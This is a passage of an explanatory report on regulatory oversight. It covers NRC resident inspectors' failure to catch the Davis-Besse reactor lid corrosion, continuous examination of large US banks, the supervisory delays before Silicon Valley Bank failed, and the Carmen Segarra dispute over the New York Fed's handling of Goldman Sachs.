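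Even so, the GAO was not sure that a full staff would have pursued the signs. The staff did not know that acid and rust around a reactor could mean the lid was corroding. The regional inspector who oversaw the lid inspection in 2000 did not know of the NRC's own bulletins and letters on acid corrosion, though the agency issued only about six such documents a year on all subjects. The senior resident had inspected the corroded valve the year before, but the experience reassured him, because he had judged the company's programme for controlling acid favourably and trusted it to work on the lid. Some engineers at the plant did know what rust in the acid could mean. In May 2001 one of them gave a talk on the valve at an industry workshop, and the final slide read "May your boric acid always be white!"

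NRC guidance also did little to help inspectors find the problem. The agency's procedure for inspecting plants' control of boric acid was optional, nobody used it in the 1999 valve inspection, and the NRC dropped it in 2000. A plant had to shut down if it found any leak through the reactor's pressure barrier, but it could keep running while losing up to 1 gallon a minute from unidentified sources. FirstEnergy later estimated that the tube beside the cavity had leaked 0.025 gallons a minute, a fortieth of that limit. An inspector who compared the plant's total unidentified leakage with the limit had no reason to worry.

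The limits rested on an assumption the industry and the NRC had agreed on in 1993, that a plant would notice a leaking tube long before the acid did serious damage. But tests had shown that leaking acid could corrode steel at up to 4 inches a year, fast enough to go through the lid in about 20 months, less than the two years between refuelling shutdowns. Few NRC staff knew of the tests. The NRC task force did not think the guidance fully explained why the residents missed the damage. Residents already had instructions to read the plant's problem reports for anything that might affect safety, and the task force thought the red-brown deposits should have qualified.

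Trust in the company made this worse. The NRC considered FirstEnergy a "good performer" and gave the plant only green ratings from April 2000 until the cavity was discovered. Regional managers spent much less time discussing plants with that reputation. In 1999 inspection reports described the clogging and rust as a "distraction to plant personnel" and recorded that FirstEnergy would search for the source at the next shutdown. No NRC inspector checked whether it did. In February 2001 a team reviewed how the plant dealt with its problems, two and a half years after the last such review. The team read a one-line summary of the report on the deposits. The summary left out their colour and quantity, and the team chose other cases to examine. No manager had suggested looking at the leaks.

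FirstEnergy's records were also false on a central point. In work orders and later reports, the company wrote that crews had cleaned the lid properly in 2000, but they had not. By 2004, NRC investigators and the Justice Department were looking into what the company had known.

### The decision to wait until February

In spring 2001 the Oconee plant in South Carolina found cracks running around several tubes in a reactor lid. These are more dangerous than lengthwise cracks because they can make a tube break off. In August the NRC asked the owners of the most vulnerable reactors to inspect their tubes by 31 December or show that waiting was safe. FirstEnergy wanted to wait for its refuelling shutdown at the end of March 2002. The other six reactors from the same manufacturer all had cracked and leaking tubes, and a FirstEnergy manager agreed that Davis-Besse probably did too.

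NRC staff judged in September that the plant met only one of five safety principles, and they drafted an order to shut it down. They believed they needed direct proof of a leak to order a shutdown for breaking the leak rule, and they could get that proof only by shutting the plant down to look. They therefore based the draft on a potential hazard. At the end of November FirstEnergy offered to run the reactor slightly cooler, to assign an operator to start emergency cooling if a tube broke, and to shut down by 16 February. The NRC accepted within days. One official regarded the measures as "window dressing", and the agency later learned that the operator would also have other duties.

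The NRC's risk estimate did not support the delay. The NRC put the chance that a tube would break and cause a serious leak at 1 in 50 a year, and the chance that such a leak would damage the core at 1 in 370, which gives a combined risk of about 1 in 18,500 a year. Under its guidance for changes to a plant's licence, the NRC generally refuses anything that raises the yearly risk by more than 1 in 100,000, and the estimate was over five times that limit. Officials argued that the risk would last only seven weeks. The NRC calculated a risk of 1 in 200,000 for that period, ten times the limit of 1 in 2 million in its guidance for relaxing operating limits. The estimate also left out corrosion, so the true risk was higher.

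The NRC's inspector general concluded in December 2002 that the agency had allowed the delay largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. The NRC disputed this. The GAO found nothing in the agency's records to support or refute the inspector general's conclusion, partly because officials had not documented the meeting at which they made the decision. The plant ran for seven more weeks with a badly weakened lid, though the delay did not cause the corrosion.

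### Which step failed, and whether familiarity was the cause

The resident inspectors had seen most of the signs but missed the damage because they did not understand what the signs had in common. Each sign looked minor alone, and nobody at the NRC connected them.

The residents escalated some warning signs but not others. The senior resident did not report the acid on the lid, so the regional office never had the chance to investigate it. But the residents did discuss the coolers and filters with their supervisor, who recorded them in his logbook many times over about three years and said he normally raised such matters at the region's daily meeting. He did not tell anyone to investigate. Another manager in the same office, whose staff oversaw the lid inspection in 2000, told the inspector general that he had not known about the acid leaks and might have sent inspectors if someone had asked.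 Most senior regional managers did not recall hearing about them. The residents could have escalated more, but NRC officials told the GAO that the agency would have acted only on signs it considered a significant safety concern, and almost nobody saw these signs that way. In late 2001 headquarters failed to act, letting the plant run even though it knew the tubes were probably leaking.

The GAO attributes the residents' inaction to not knowing what the signs meant, thinking they already understood the cause, and having too little time. The residents trusted FirstEnergy's explanations, and years of daily contact may be part of the reason, but the evidence does not show that they had grown too close to the plant's staff. Visiting inspectors made the same mistake. Some examined parts of the lid during the 1998 and 2000 shutdowns and did not remember seeing any acid. Others checked radiation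 safety for the crews cleaning the coolers in 1999 and 2001 but did not examine why the coolers kept clogging. If closeness had been the main problem, visitors should have done better. The most direct accusation that the NRC had put the company's interests first concerned the shutdown decision, which residents did not make.

The resident inspectors may have missed the damage more because they were used to the fault than because they were close to the staff. By 2001 plant staff treated cleaning the coolers as routine maintenance and scheduled other jobs around it. A resident who heard about it every few weeks could easily have come to see it the same way. Nobody tested this, but it is a risk of being on site every day that rules against socialising do not address.

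### What the NRC changed for residents

The task force made 51 recommendations, and senior managers endorsed all but two, according to NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force*. Several called for the agency to train inspectors to question a company's explanations, have them assess problems and repairs that a plant had left unresolved for years, and respond in stages as unexplained leaks grew, well before they reached the legal limit.

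By March 2004 the NRC had carried out 21 of the recommendations. It had trained inspectors on boric acid and cracking and revised its guidance on how they check that plants find and fix their own problems. It had also required owners to examine reactor lids more thoroughly. That month it let Davis-Besse restart, on condition that every year for five years FirstEnergy commission an independent assessment of its safety culture, meaning how far staff and managers put safety first. In 2009 the NRC was satisfied that the company had corrected the organisational problems behind the damage.

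The GAO thought these changes made another corroded lid unlikely, but that the NRC would still struggle to notice other kinds of decline. It recommended that the agency develop a way to detect early changes in a company's performance or approach to safety. The NRC refused, saying that such involvement in a company's operations would amount to managing the plant. The GAO replied that it was asking the agency to analyse data, which would not require it to tell anyone how to run a reactor.

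## Continuous supervision of the largest US banks

Bank examiners can observe much less directly than the NRC's resident inspectors can, so they depend even more on the firm's own account. A resident inspector can look at a valve to see whether it is open, but a bank's risks lie in its loans, its investments and its promises to depositors, which examiners learn about mostly by reading the bank's reports and questioning its managers.

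### Who examines a big bank, and on what authority

Every US bank that takes insured deposits has one main federal regulator, which depends largely on the bank's charter. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024), a study of how regulators escalate problems, describes how national banks answer to the OCC, while state-chartered banks answer to the Federal Reserve (the Fed) if they have joined its system and otherwise to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits. The Fed also oversees the banks' parent companies, and its dedicated programme for the largest groups covers the eight US groups that count as systemically important.

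The OCC's power to examine comes from section 481 of title 12 of the US Code, according to its *Examinations Overview*. Section 1820(d) also requires all three regulators to examine each insured bank fully, on site, at least once every 12 months, or every 18 months for some small banks in good condition. The regulators chose to meet this duty at the largest banks with resident teams. According to the OCC's handbook *Large Bank Supervision* (2022), the agency counts all the work its examiners do at a large bank over the year as the full examination. It can decide how much of that work to do on the bank's premises. The Fed's authority over parent companies comes from the Bank Holding Company Act of 1956, and Congress strengthened it after the 2008 financial crisis.

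### The team

In *Supervising Large, Complex Financial Institutions*, Eisenbach, Haughwout and colleagues (2017) described supervision at the New York Fed, their employer, but did not try to judge whether it works. In 2014, the teams for the largest firms in the district each had the equivalent of 8 to 21 full-time staff, with an average of 12. Specialists in particular risks, such as credit or liquidity (whether a firm can raise enough cash to pay what it owes), added about nine per firm, for a total of about 20 people from the New York Fed alone. These figures are based on employees' own records of their hours.

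The Bank Policy Institute, the banks' lobby group, gives a much higher figure in *The Bank Examination Problem, and How to Fix It* (2024). It claims that the largest banks have hundreds of full-time examiners, with a dozen or more examinations under way at any time. The group admits that the number is anecdotal, and it has an interest in making supervision look heavy. Spreading the OCC's roughly 720 large-bank examiners of 2018 evenly over the 28 institutions in its 2024 large-bank programme would give each about 26. The biggest banks surely have more than the average, and several agencies examine them, so a total above 100 is plausible at a few banks, but the official figures neither confirm nor rule out "hundreds".

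At the New York Fed, a senior supervisory officer leads each team and deals with the bank's chief executive and board, while a deputy runs the team day to day. Financial analysts follow earnings, capital and liquidity, and other members specialise in a line of business or in the bank's governance. Risk specialists report to the team's leader and to the head of their own department, so one of their two managers has no particular tie to the bank.

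In the decade before about 2014, these teams spent roughly 90% of their hours in offices that the banks provided. The New York Fed then began moving them to its own building, partly to protect their independence, and foreign regulators gave the OCC similar advice, as American Banker reported. Examiners can now read much of what they need remotely, so a team can be permanently assigned to a bank without being based there.

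### A year of supervision

The team at the New York Fed starts the year by listing the main risks to the bank. The senior officer then writes a supervision plan, which covers monitoring, examinations and the team's share of reviews that compare several banks. A committee of senior officials from across the Fed sets the final priorities and discusses the plan with the team twice a year. The New York Fed doesn't show the bank its plan, but OCC examiners discuss their strategy with the bank's managers as they draw it up. These discussions help the bank have the right people ready, but they also give managers an idea of where examiners will not be looking.

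Examiners monitor the bank all year. They meet managers regularly, with or without an agenda, and ask how the bank reached recent decisions. A stock question is "How did you get comfortable with that decision?" They often put the same question to several people, because inconsistent answers may point to a problem. In 2014, the New York Fed's large-firm teams spent about 60% of their time on monitoring, administration and other duties.

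Every quarter, generally within 55 days of its end, OCC examiners also review the bank's accounts and assess seven kinds of risk, including credit, liquidity and interest rate risk. For each, they judge how much risk the bank is taking, how well it manages that risk, and whether the risk is likely to grow over the next 12 months. A bank can take a lot of risk without drawing criticism if its examiners think it manages the risk well and has enough capital to absorb any losses.

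When monitoring raises a question that examiners can't settle, they look more closely. Teams at the New York Fed often prefer an informal inquiry, which they can start quickly. A formal targeted examination takes longer. The team notifies the bank in writing and requests information, states its aims in a memo, and may test individual transactions. It then writes up its conclusions, presents them to managers at a closing meeting and sends a report. An examination may cover a single product. For credit cards, for instance, OCC examiners might look at fraud, processing errors and the effect of low introductory interest rates.

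Colleagues outside the team review important conclusions before the bank receives them, a step known as vetting. At the New York Fed, the reviewers can include risk specialists, senior managers and, for the largest firms, the Fed-wide committee. At the OCC, senior officials, lawyers and specialists discuss proposed findings with the examiners, who must record why any proposed finding was left out of the letter to a large bank. Vetting makes it harder for an examiner who is too friendly with a bank to treat it leniently. It also lets senior officials soften findings, as a New York Fed examiner accused her superiors of trying to do with one about Goldman Sachs. Having no formal vetting is not clearly safer. The FDIC had no such process for large banks when the GAO reviewed it, and examiners from two banks complained that managers changed their conclusions without consulting them or resisted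 other views.

At the end of the cycle, the examiners rate the bank. All three regulators score banks from 1 (best) to 5 on capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk (CAMELS). They also give an overall score, which is a judgement rather than an average. The Fed rates the largest holding companies separately on capital, liquidity, and governance and controls, using grades such as "broadly meets expectations" and "deficient". The regulators send the ratings to the bank's board in confidence. Banks take the ratings seriously because a poor one can prevent a merger or expansion.

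### What examiners see and what they must ask for

Examiners receive much of what they read without asking for it. The New York Fed's teams get daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports on a firm's performance and risks, and have access to its internal reporting systems. They also get the papers that go to senior managers and the board, which show what the directors knew when they made a decision.

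For anything else, such as records of individual transactions or a special set of data, examiners have to ask. They can request any report or data that the firm produces, so reading all the information is harder than getting it. Robert Wilmers, then chief executive of M&T Bank, told shareholders that six agencies had carried out 27 examinations of the bank in 2016. The Bank Policy Institute quotes him as counting more than 1,200 requests before the examiners arrived, which the bank answered with over 225,000 pages, and another 2,500 once they were on site. Eisenbach and colleagues acknowledge that the volume makes a detailed assessment difficult. Examiners read the regular reports mainly for changes, so a risk that has been high for years may not stand out, as with the clogged air coolers at Davis-Besse.

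OCC examiners must review a sample of the internal auditors' working papers in every cycle, but they need their supervisors' approval to read the outside auditors' papers. They also need a senior OCC official's approval to check the bank's records by contacting customers directly, which they rarely do. Most of their evidence therefore comes from the bank, and its internal auditors are the main check on what managers report.

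### From a remark to a public order

An examiner who sees a problem can raise it in a meeting or as an informal observation. The first formal step is a "matter requiring attention", the usual form of a finding in bank supervision. Eisenbach and colleagues counted the measures that the largest firms the New York Fed supervises received between January 2011 and November 2014. They rounded the counts to the nearest ten.

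| Measure | What the bank must do | Public? | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informal observation | Nothing formal | No | Not counted |
| Matter requiring attention | Fix the problem within a reasonable time | No | 1,340 |
| Matter requiring immediate attention | Fix the problem at once | No | 160 |
| Private agreement, such as a memorandum of understanding | Carry out agreed repairs, often under restrictions | No | 20 |
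| Formal action, such as a written agreement, a cease-and-desist order or a fine | Comply, or face fines, limits on growth or forced sales | Usually | 20 |

There were 60 to 100 findings for every formal action, allowing for rounding. The Fed treats nearly everything below a formal action as confidential, so the public sees very little of what examiners find. Supervisors can skip the earlier steps and issue an order if the problem is bad enough.

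A bank that receives a finding draws up a repair plan, and the examiners check that the plan has worked before they close the finding. In urgent findings, "immediate" refers to starting repairs, which can take much longer to finish. On average, the urgent findings that the New York Fed had closed by November 2014 had taken a year, and those still open had been open for 1.8 years. The OCC uses a single category for minor and urgent findings. GAO analysed all 6,775 findings that the OCC issued from January 2018 to May 2023 and estimated that 72% closed within two years, while about 12% stayed open for more than four. Many of the oldest concerned technology or how the bank was run, and such problems take a long time to fix.

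Ratings largely determine when supervisors go beyond issuing findings. An overall score of 3 generally leads the Fed to seek an informal agreement and the OCC to take formal action. A score of 4 or 5 generally leads both agencies to take formal action. Supervisors also consider how many findings are open and whether the bank has fixed earlier ones on time.

### Silicon Valley Bank, 2021 to 2023

The public seldom learns what happens to a finding. After Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) failed in March 2023, however, the Federal Reserve published supervisory letters that it would normally have kept secret, because it judged that the public interest outweighed confidentiality. SVB was a state-chartered bank in California that had grown very fast. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco and the state's regulator supervised it jointly. It was not among the eight systemically important banks, which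 have the largest permanent teams, and until 2021 it belonged to the Fed's programme for regional banks, which relied less on continuous monitoring.

SVB's business was highly concentrated, and most of its deposits were too large for federal insurance to cover in full. It had invested heavily in government bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose, so it would have to sell them at a loss if many depositors left at once. The dates below come from the Federal Reserve's review of its own supervision.

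| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| February 2021 | SVB's parent company passes $100 billion in assets and moves into the Fed's programme for large banks. |
| May to July 2021 | The outgoing team rates the bank and its parent satisfactory, and the bank's liquidity strong. |
| 2 November 2021 | The new team issues six findings on liquidity, two of them for immediate attention. |
| 31 May 2022 | The team issues three more for immediate attention, on the board, risk management and internal audit. |
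| 17 August 2022 | Regulators lower the bank's overall rating from 2 to 3 and rate the parent's governance deficient. Fed staff are by then planning a private agreement. |
| 15 November 2022 | The team issues a finding on how SVB models interest rate risk. |
| 1 December 2022 | The team warns senior Fed officials in a memo that liquidity is SVB's greatest exposure in a recession. |
| 10 March 2023 | Regulators close SVB, which has 31 open findings, 12 of them for immediate attention. The agreement is still a draft. |

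In November 2021 the examiners correctly identified SVB's liquidity weakness, criticising its plan for raising cash in an emergency, its stress tests and its analysis of which depositors might leave. During 2022 customers withdrew a net $49 billion, or 12.5% of their total balances, and managers had to use parts of the emergency plan while the finding about it was still open. All six liquidity findings were open when the bank failed 16 months after receiving them.

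The examiners did less well on interest rates. They rated SVB's sensitivity to market risk satisfactory every year from 2017 to 2022, and only one of the 31 open findings concerned that risk. The November 2021 examination reviewed SVB's liquidity management separately from its balance sheet, and in August 2022 the Fed still rated the bank's own liquidity satisfactory. The supervisors saw the separate risks growing but underestimated the danger of combining so many similar depositors with SVB's bond portfolio.

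### Why the agreement was still a draft

SVB's supervisors lost time when the bank changed programmes. The San Francisco Fed had not planned for the change and built the new team only after the bank had crossed the threshold. In March 2021 it asked for 12 more staff, to bring the total to 20, and got approval in June. By December 2022 the team had 15 people. Across the Fed, supervision staff fell by 3% between 2016 and 2022 while the banking industry's assets grew by 37%. The Fed also suspended some examinations early in the pandemic, while SVB was growing fastest.

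In autumn 2021, the new team considered rating SVB's governance deficient. Fed officials in San Francisco and Washington decided they did not yet have enough evidence, since the previous team had rated the bank satisfactory only months before. They delayed the ratings until after the governance examination in 2022, so SVB received its first ratings as a large bank 18 months after becoming one.

Fed staff told the reviewers that expectations had changed after 2018 and that they felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more proof before criticising one, although no written policy required it. In 2021 they told SVB to expect a private agreement about its information technology, then dropped the plan because they thought the Fed's policymakers would not support it. The review treats this shift in culture as a contributing cause but describes its effect as hard to judge.

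The 2022 draft enforcement action had to pass through the San Francisco Fed, the Board's supervision staff, its lawyers and the California regulator. Staff also waited to see whether upcoming examinations would add to it. The OCC aims, where possible, to present a bank with a proposed enforcement action within 180 days of starting the examination that prompted it. Even counting only from the August downgrade, 205 days passed before SVB failed. GAO found a similar delay at another large institution, where the Fed took about ten months after a downgrade to take informal action.

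Supervisors elsewhere in the Fed did little to speed this up. The Board in Washington grades each Reserve Bank's supervision, and for 2022 it rated San Francisco's large-bank programme "strong" and praised the team assigned to SVB. The Board staff who did the grading had taken part in the decisions they graded. The review warned that Reserve Bank staff might defer to people who also judge their work.

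SVB's examiners escalated their concerns too slowly, and nobody had yet forced the bank to act. An agreement signed in late 2022 might not have saved it, because the bonds had already lost much of their value. An agreement a year earlier would have had a better chance. Most of the delays before August 2022 had nothing to do with examiners' access to the bank.

### Too little force or too little focus

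The Federal Reserve (2023) blamed SVB's managers and board first, but conceded that its own supervisors "failed to take forceful enough action". In its summary of the review, it also said that supervisors had not appreciated how vulnerable the bank was becoming. The banks' lobby group instead concludes that the bank had "too many examiners, not too few". It notes that supervisors spent 25,000 hours on SVB in 2022. By its count, 13 of the 31 open findings concerned information technology and security, and six concerned liquidity. Testimony to the House Oversight Committee (2023) likewise compared such supervision to management consulting and called for examiners to concentrate on the core financial risks that led to the failure.

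The count supports the complaint about focus. The Federal Reserve OIG's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) comes close to the same complaint, recommending guidance that would require examiners to assess both future risks and relevant financial indicators. The complaint about numbers is weaker, because supervisory hours at SVB fell from 2017 to 2020 while the bank grew, and rose only once it entered the large-bank programme. The lobby group is also wrong that SVB's last overall rating was satisfactory, since the Fed had lowered it to 3 seven months before the bank failed.

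The GAO also found a legal gap: the Fed had only guidance on governance for banks like SVB, and a rule it adopted in 2021 confirmed that it could not punish a bank merely for ignoring guidance. Since 2014 the OCC has had enforceable standards for how banks with at least $50 billion in assets govern themselves and manage risk. Its examiners told the GAO that being able to point to a regulation made it easier to escalate. Fed officials replied that they could already act against unsafe practices and that findings had been enough to deal with weak governance. The GAO thought the gap might have delayed action at SVB and recommended closing it. The Fed neither agreed nor disagreed with the recommendation.

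The OCC did better in the GAO's comparison, following its own escalation rules in the sampled cases. The GAO chose 20 institutions per regulator to cover different sizes and regions, so the sample cannot show how the agencies perform overall.

### Narrower grounds and fewer staff, 2025 and 2026

Since 2025 the regulators have moved towards the banks' view. On 20 March 2025 the OCC removed reputation risk from its large-bank handbook, reducing its categories of risk from eight to seven. The Bank Policy Institute had complained that examiners used the category against conduct that was safe, sound and legal. In September 2026 the OCC announced that it was reducing the examination burden on its smallest banks.

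In October 2025 the OCC and the FDIC went further, proposing to limit matters requiring attention to violations of law and practices that could materially harm a bank's finances or cost the deposit insurance fund a material sum. That autumn the Fed told its examiners to put material financial risks ahead of procedures and paperwork. The agencies argued that examiners had been spending too much time on issues that would never bring down a bank. In November 2025 the Fed also decided that a large banking group with a single "deficient" rating could still count as well managed, and dropped the presumption that such a rating should lead to enforcement.

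At SVB, a narrower test might have removed many of the technology findings and left examiners more time for interest rates. But a governance rating prompted the private agreement in 2022, and governance judgements are the hardest to tie to a financial loss in advance. Because that was a single "deficient" rating, the Fed would not have presumed under the new rules that any agreement was needed.

The OCC announced in 2025 that it would merge the units supervising large and smaller banks so that examiners could share expertise. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, told staff in October 2025 that the Board's supervision division would shrink by about 30%, to around 350 people, by the end of 2026, partly by removing layers of management. Michael Barr, a Fed governor who had led the SVB review, objected that weaker supervision would leave examiners slower to act on problems.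 The cuts fall on the Board's staff in Washington, not directly on the Reserve Banks' teams at the banks. At SVB, the agreement waited for approval in Washington, among other places. Fewer layers of management could shorten that wait, but only if enough people remain to review agreements.

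## The New York Fed's examiners at Goldman Sachs

In spring 2009 William Dudley, the new president of the New York Fed, asked David Beim why its supervisors had not pressed the big banks harder before the financial crisis. Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University and former banker, had studied the New York Fed's examinations in 1997 and recommended monitoring banks continuously instead of examining them at the end of each year. Dudley gave him eight senior staff and permission to ask anyone anything, on the understanding that the results would stay secret. According to the investigative news organisation ProPublica, the team interviewed dozens of employees, and Beim's report ran to 27 pages.

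### Deference, fear and consensus

Beim found that New York Fed staff had noticed the risks building up before 2008 and had given long presentations about them. But he said no meeting ended with anyone proposing what to do next.

Some employees told Beim that part of the explanation was too much deference to the banks, which made supervisors less forceful in looking for problems and following them up. He thought some of this came from the ordinary wish to get along with people one sees every day. Many examiners also thought that being friendly was the easiest way to get information. Specialists complained that the "relationship managers", who dealt with a bank from day to day, controlled access to it.

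Examiners also feared their own superiors. "Until I know what my boss thinks, I don't want to tell you," one employee said. Managers wanted everyone to agree before acting. Beim accepted that consensus usually leads to better decisions, but here it caused delay. Colleagues also cut findings back until only the most clear-cut problems reached the bank.

One manager said he had seen capture "set in" within three weeks of starting the job. Senior officials asked Beim to remove the remark, and he refused. If capture can happen that quickly, moving examiners every few years will not prevent it. But this was one person's impression, and all the interviewees were looking back after a disaster, when it was obvious which warnings had mattered.

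Beim advised the New York Fed to hire experts who would contradict their bosses, even if some were "disruptive personalities", and to assess staff on their willingness to speak up. Dudley thanked him, and Beim says Dudley never contacted him about it again. A commission investigating the crisis published the report in 2011 among hundreds of other documents, and hardly anyone noticed it.

### A specialist joins the team

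The New York Fed reorganised its teams in 2011. Until then, the staff it stationed at the banks were mainly generalists, who called in risk specialists when needed. After the change, it stationed specialists there too and let them run their own examinations. The relationship managers became "business-line specialists", who were supposed to learn how the bank made its money.

Carmen Segarra, a lawyer who had spent more than 13 years helping banks comply with regulations, joined the New York Fed on 31 October 2011 and was assigned to Goldman Sachs. She reported to Johnathon Kim, who managed the legal and compliance specialists, and to Michael Silva, who led the team at Goldman. Silva had helped Beim with his inquiry and had been chief of staff to Dudley's predecessor, but he had never worked as an examiner.

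Segarra soon clashed with the business-line specialists. This American Life's *The Secret Recordings of Carmen Segarra*, a radio programme made with ProPublica, describes a meeting at which a Goldman executive said that some consumer laws did not apply to clients who were rich enough. When Segarra wanted to follow this up, a Fed colleague told her that she hadn't heard the remark. Another attendee confirmed the exchange. Segarra says a colleague then asked her to change the minutes of a different meeting, and that Silva told her that credibility at the Fed depended on perceptions rather than reality. She bought a small recorder and secretly taped about 46 hours of meetings.

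### The Santander deal

Late on Friday 6 January 2012, Goldman emailed its examiners about a deal with the Spanish bank Banco Santander, which closed that Sunday. European regulators wanted banks to hold more capital, and Santander could reduce the amount it needed by transferring shares in its Brazilian subsidiary to Goldman, which would return them a few years later. Silva estimated Goldman's fee at $40 million and thought the firm might make hundreds of millions more by trading. He considered the deal legal but "shady", because it made Santander look healthier than it was. The New York Fed's general counsel had already told him not to claim powers that the Fed didn't have.

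Segarra found a clause that seemed to require Goldman to get a "no objection" from the Fed. Before the team met Goldman's executives, Silva said he had never given one and asked to raise the matter himself. He wanted to keep the executives nervous. At the meeting, the executives brought up the clause first and said it did not oblige them to get approval. More than an hour in, Silva asked whether the requirement had "dropped out at some point", his only question about it. The examiners then moved on.

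Afterwards, before Goldman had sent the documents the team wanted, one of the Fed's lawyers praised the thoroughness of the firm's process. An examiner worried that Goldman might stop disclosing such deals and suggested telling the firm that the team's questions were not necessarily a criticism. Segarra thought the examiner was afraid, since banks are legally required to answer the Fed's questions. But examiners can't ask about a deal they don't know about, and Goldman had volunteered this one.

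The team later discussed sending a letter of concern that would not require Goldman to do anything. Segarra pointed out that Goldman might have skipped its money-laundering checks, which would have given the Fed grounds for stronger action, but her colleagues ignored her. Silva was satisfied that the firm would think twice next time, because "we fussed at them pretty good".

The recordings leave out some of what the New York Fed did. Dudley described its actions at a November 2014 hearing, published as the Senate Banking Committee's *Improving Financial Institution Supervision* (2015). He said that the New York Fed had consulted the Bank of Spain, which did not object, and had judged that the deal did not threaten Goldman's reputation enough to justify stopping it. He said it had also followed up on the clause, which Silva had barely raised in the meeting, by making Goldman tell Santander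 that the Fed had not approved the deal and show that it had not claimed such approval for other deals.

### "No policy" or a poor one

Segarra's main task was to establish whether Goldman had a firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest as of 1 November 2011. The subject was embarrassing for the firm. In one deal, it advised the energy company El Paso on a sale to Kinder Morgan while holding a stake of about $4 billion in Kinder Morgan. Goldman therefore stood to gain from a low price, although its client wanted a high one.

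Segarra measured Goldman against SR 08-08, a 2008 Federal Reserve letter on how large banks should manage compliance. Over nearly seven months she collected hundreds of pages and documented at least 15 meetings on the subject. A Goldman executive told examiners that there was "no one policy per se". The head of conflicts said the firm's policy did not define a conflict of interest. Goldman took months to supply its divisions' policies, which showed that two of the six divisions had none for the period and another's was incomplete. In spring 2012, specialists stationed at other banks reviewed the evidence and agreed with Segarra, according to her and another examiner who was there.

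In May, Silva was considering telling Goldman that it had no conflict-of-interest policy when a business-line specialist pointed to the conflicts section of the firm's published code of conduct. The section was a few general paragraphs long, and two experts who had examined banks told reporters it would not meet the Fed's guidance. Still, it made the claim that Goldman had no policy harder to defend.

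Silva and his deputy then called Segarra in and told her to give up the view that Goldman had no policy. Silva proposed saying that Goldman had the basic pieces of a policy and had to improve it dramatically. Over more than half an hour, he asked her at least seven times why she had to say there was no policy. She offered to submit her conclusion and let her superiors overrule it, but he didn't accept. At one point she agreed to call the policy poor, then added that professionally she could not agree. The following week Silva fired her, saying the New York Fed no longer trusted her not to put her own judgement ahead of everyone else's.

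Under either wording, Goldman would have had to improve its policy. Silva may simply have wanted a finding that would survive review. He told Segarra that the Fed's lawyers thought she was wrong, and that he had lost the argument over Santander because he had called the deal fraudulent. Segarra suspected that her superiors wanted to avoid a written record that would embarrass the Fed if Goldman had another scandal. In her lawsuit, she alleged that Silva worried in December 2011 about the financial harm to Goldman if clients learned how far it fell short. If that is accurate, he was considering the firm's interests as well as the strength of the case.

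### What the New York Fed and Goldman replied

The New York Fed said it dismissed Segarra "entirely on performance grounds" and not for raising concerns about any bank. It said senior members of the team had taken her concerns about the policy seriously and escalated them. It added that it reviewed conclusions in several stages because its decisions could have large effects, and that employees could take complaints to an ethics office, a hotline or an ombudsman. Silva declined to comment, citing her appeal and the confidentiality of bank supervision. Kim did not reply to reporters.

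The recordings give some support to the complaint about Segarra's performance. She sometimes interrupted people, including her bosses, and some colleagues found her abrasive. In February 2012 Kim told her that he did not question her knowledge or assessments, but that others thought she had sharp elbows. He also said she used "definitely" too much and should use it only when there was a consensus. But someone who had worked with her at the New York Fed called her "a breath of fresh air", and three people from her earlier jobs praised her conduct. Kim seems to have counted getting along with colleagues as part of performance. Beim had warned that the people he wanted the New York Fed to hire might be hard to get along with.

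Goldman replied that it had "long had a comprehensive approach" to conflicts and quoted an email in which Silva told Segarra about the code of conduct. It did not directly say whether it had a firm-wide conflicts policy during the period she examined. It also said that she had applied unsuccessfully for jobs there three times. Segarra said she had interviewed there and at most of the other big banks. ProPublica later noted that Goldman had changed its conflicts policy after the story.

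### Why the court dismissed her case

Segarra sued in October 2013. The next day a lawyer for the New York Fed asked the court to keep parts of her complaint out of the public file (Gross, 2013).

Judge Ronnie Abrams dismissed the case, *Carmen Segarra v. Federal Reserve Bank of New York et al* (2014), in April 2014 without deciding whether Goldman had complied or why Segarra had lost her job. Federal law protects an employee of a bank regulator who reports a possible breach of a "law or regulation", or a few other wrongs such as gross mismanagement. Segarra said she had reported a failure to follow SR 08-08. The judge held that the letter was only guidance, because the Fed had not sought public comment on it or published it in the federal code of regulations, and because its instructions to banks used "should" and never "must". Segarra argued that the Fed enforced the letter through orders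 against banks, including one with Goldman in September 2011, but those orders also called it guidance.

Judge Abrams also held that refusing to change a finding did not count as providing information, and that the law did not allow suits against individual colleagues. Segarra could take her other claims to a state court. She appealed. Before the oral argument, Abrams had disclosed that her husband was advising Goldman. Segarra's lawyer declined to ask for another judge, but a week after the argument the lawyer requested more details, and Abrams refused.

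The ruling left examiners less protected when they report that a bank is ignoring guidance than when they report that it has broken a rule. Much of their work concerns guidance, including guidance on how a bank governs itself, as the SVB case later showed.

### Dudley before the Senate

ProPublica and This American Life published the recordings in September 2014. Dudley, who had worked at Goldman for 21 years, testified to a Senate subcommittee on 21 November. He called regulatory capture a serious issue but said his staff acted in the public interest, and he rejected Senator Elizabeth Warren's premise that there had been a long list of failures since he took over. In prepared remarks reported by American Banker, he conceded that "we sometimes make mistakes".

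Dudley asked the senators to judge supervision by the strength of the banks, the largest of which had more than doubled their core capital since 2009. But capital rules and stress tests (which estimate a bank's losses in a crisis) could account for much of that increase even if the on-site examiners were deferential, so it is weak evidence about the dispute at Goldman.

Senator Jack Reed argued that the banks effectively chose their own regulator. Dudley replied that the directors who represent banks have no say in appointing the New York Fed's president, and that the Board in Washington must approve the appointment. Reed pointed out that banks also elect some of the directors who do vote. Senator Sherrod Brown brought up a report from the previous day that a former New York Fed examiner working at Goldman had received confidential information from an old colleague. This American Life had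 found at least seven former Fed examiners working at the firm.

### How far one team's recordings go

Other examiners had similar complaints. In January 2012 Segarra recorded specialists from other banks, who also said they were fighting over who had the final say. ProPublica's *Secret Tapes Hint at Turmoil in New York Fed Team Monitoring JPMorgan* reported that New York Fed examiners there complained of being blocked, and that some asked for transfers. Former employees told reporters they had seen the same deference as late as 2013.

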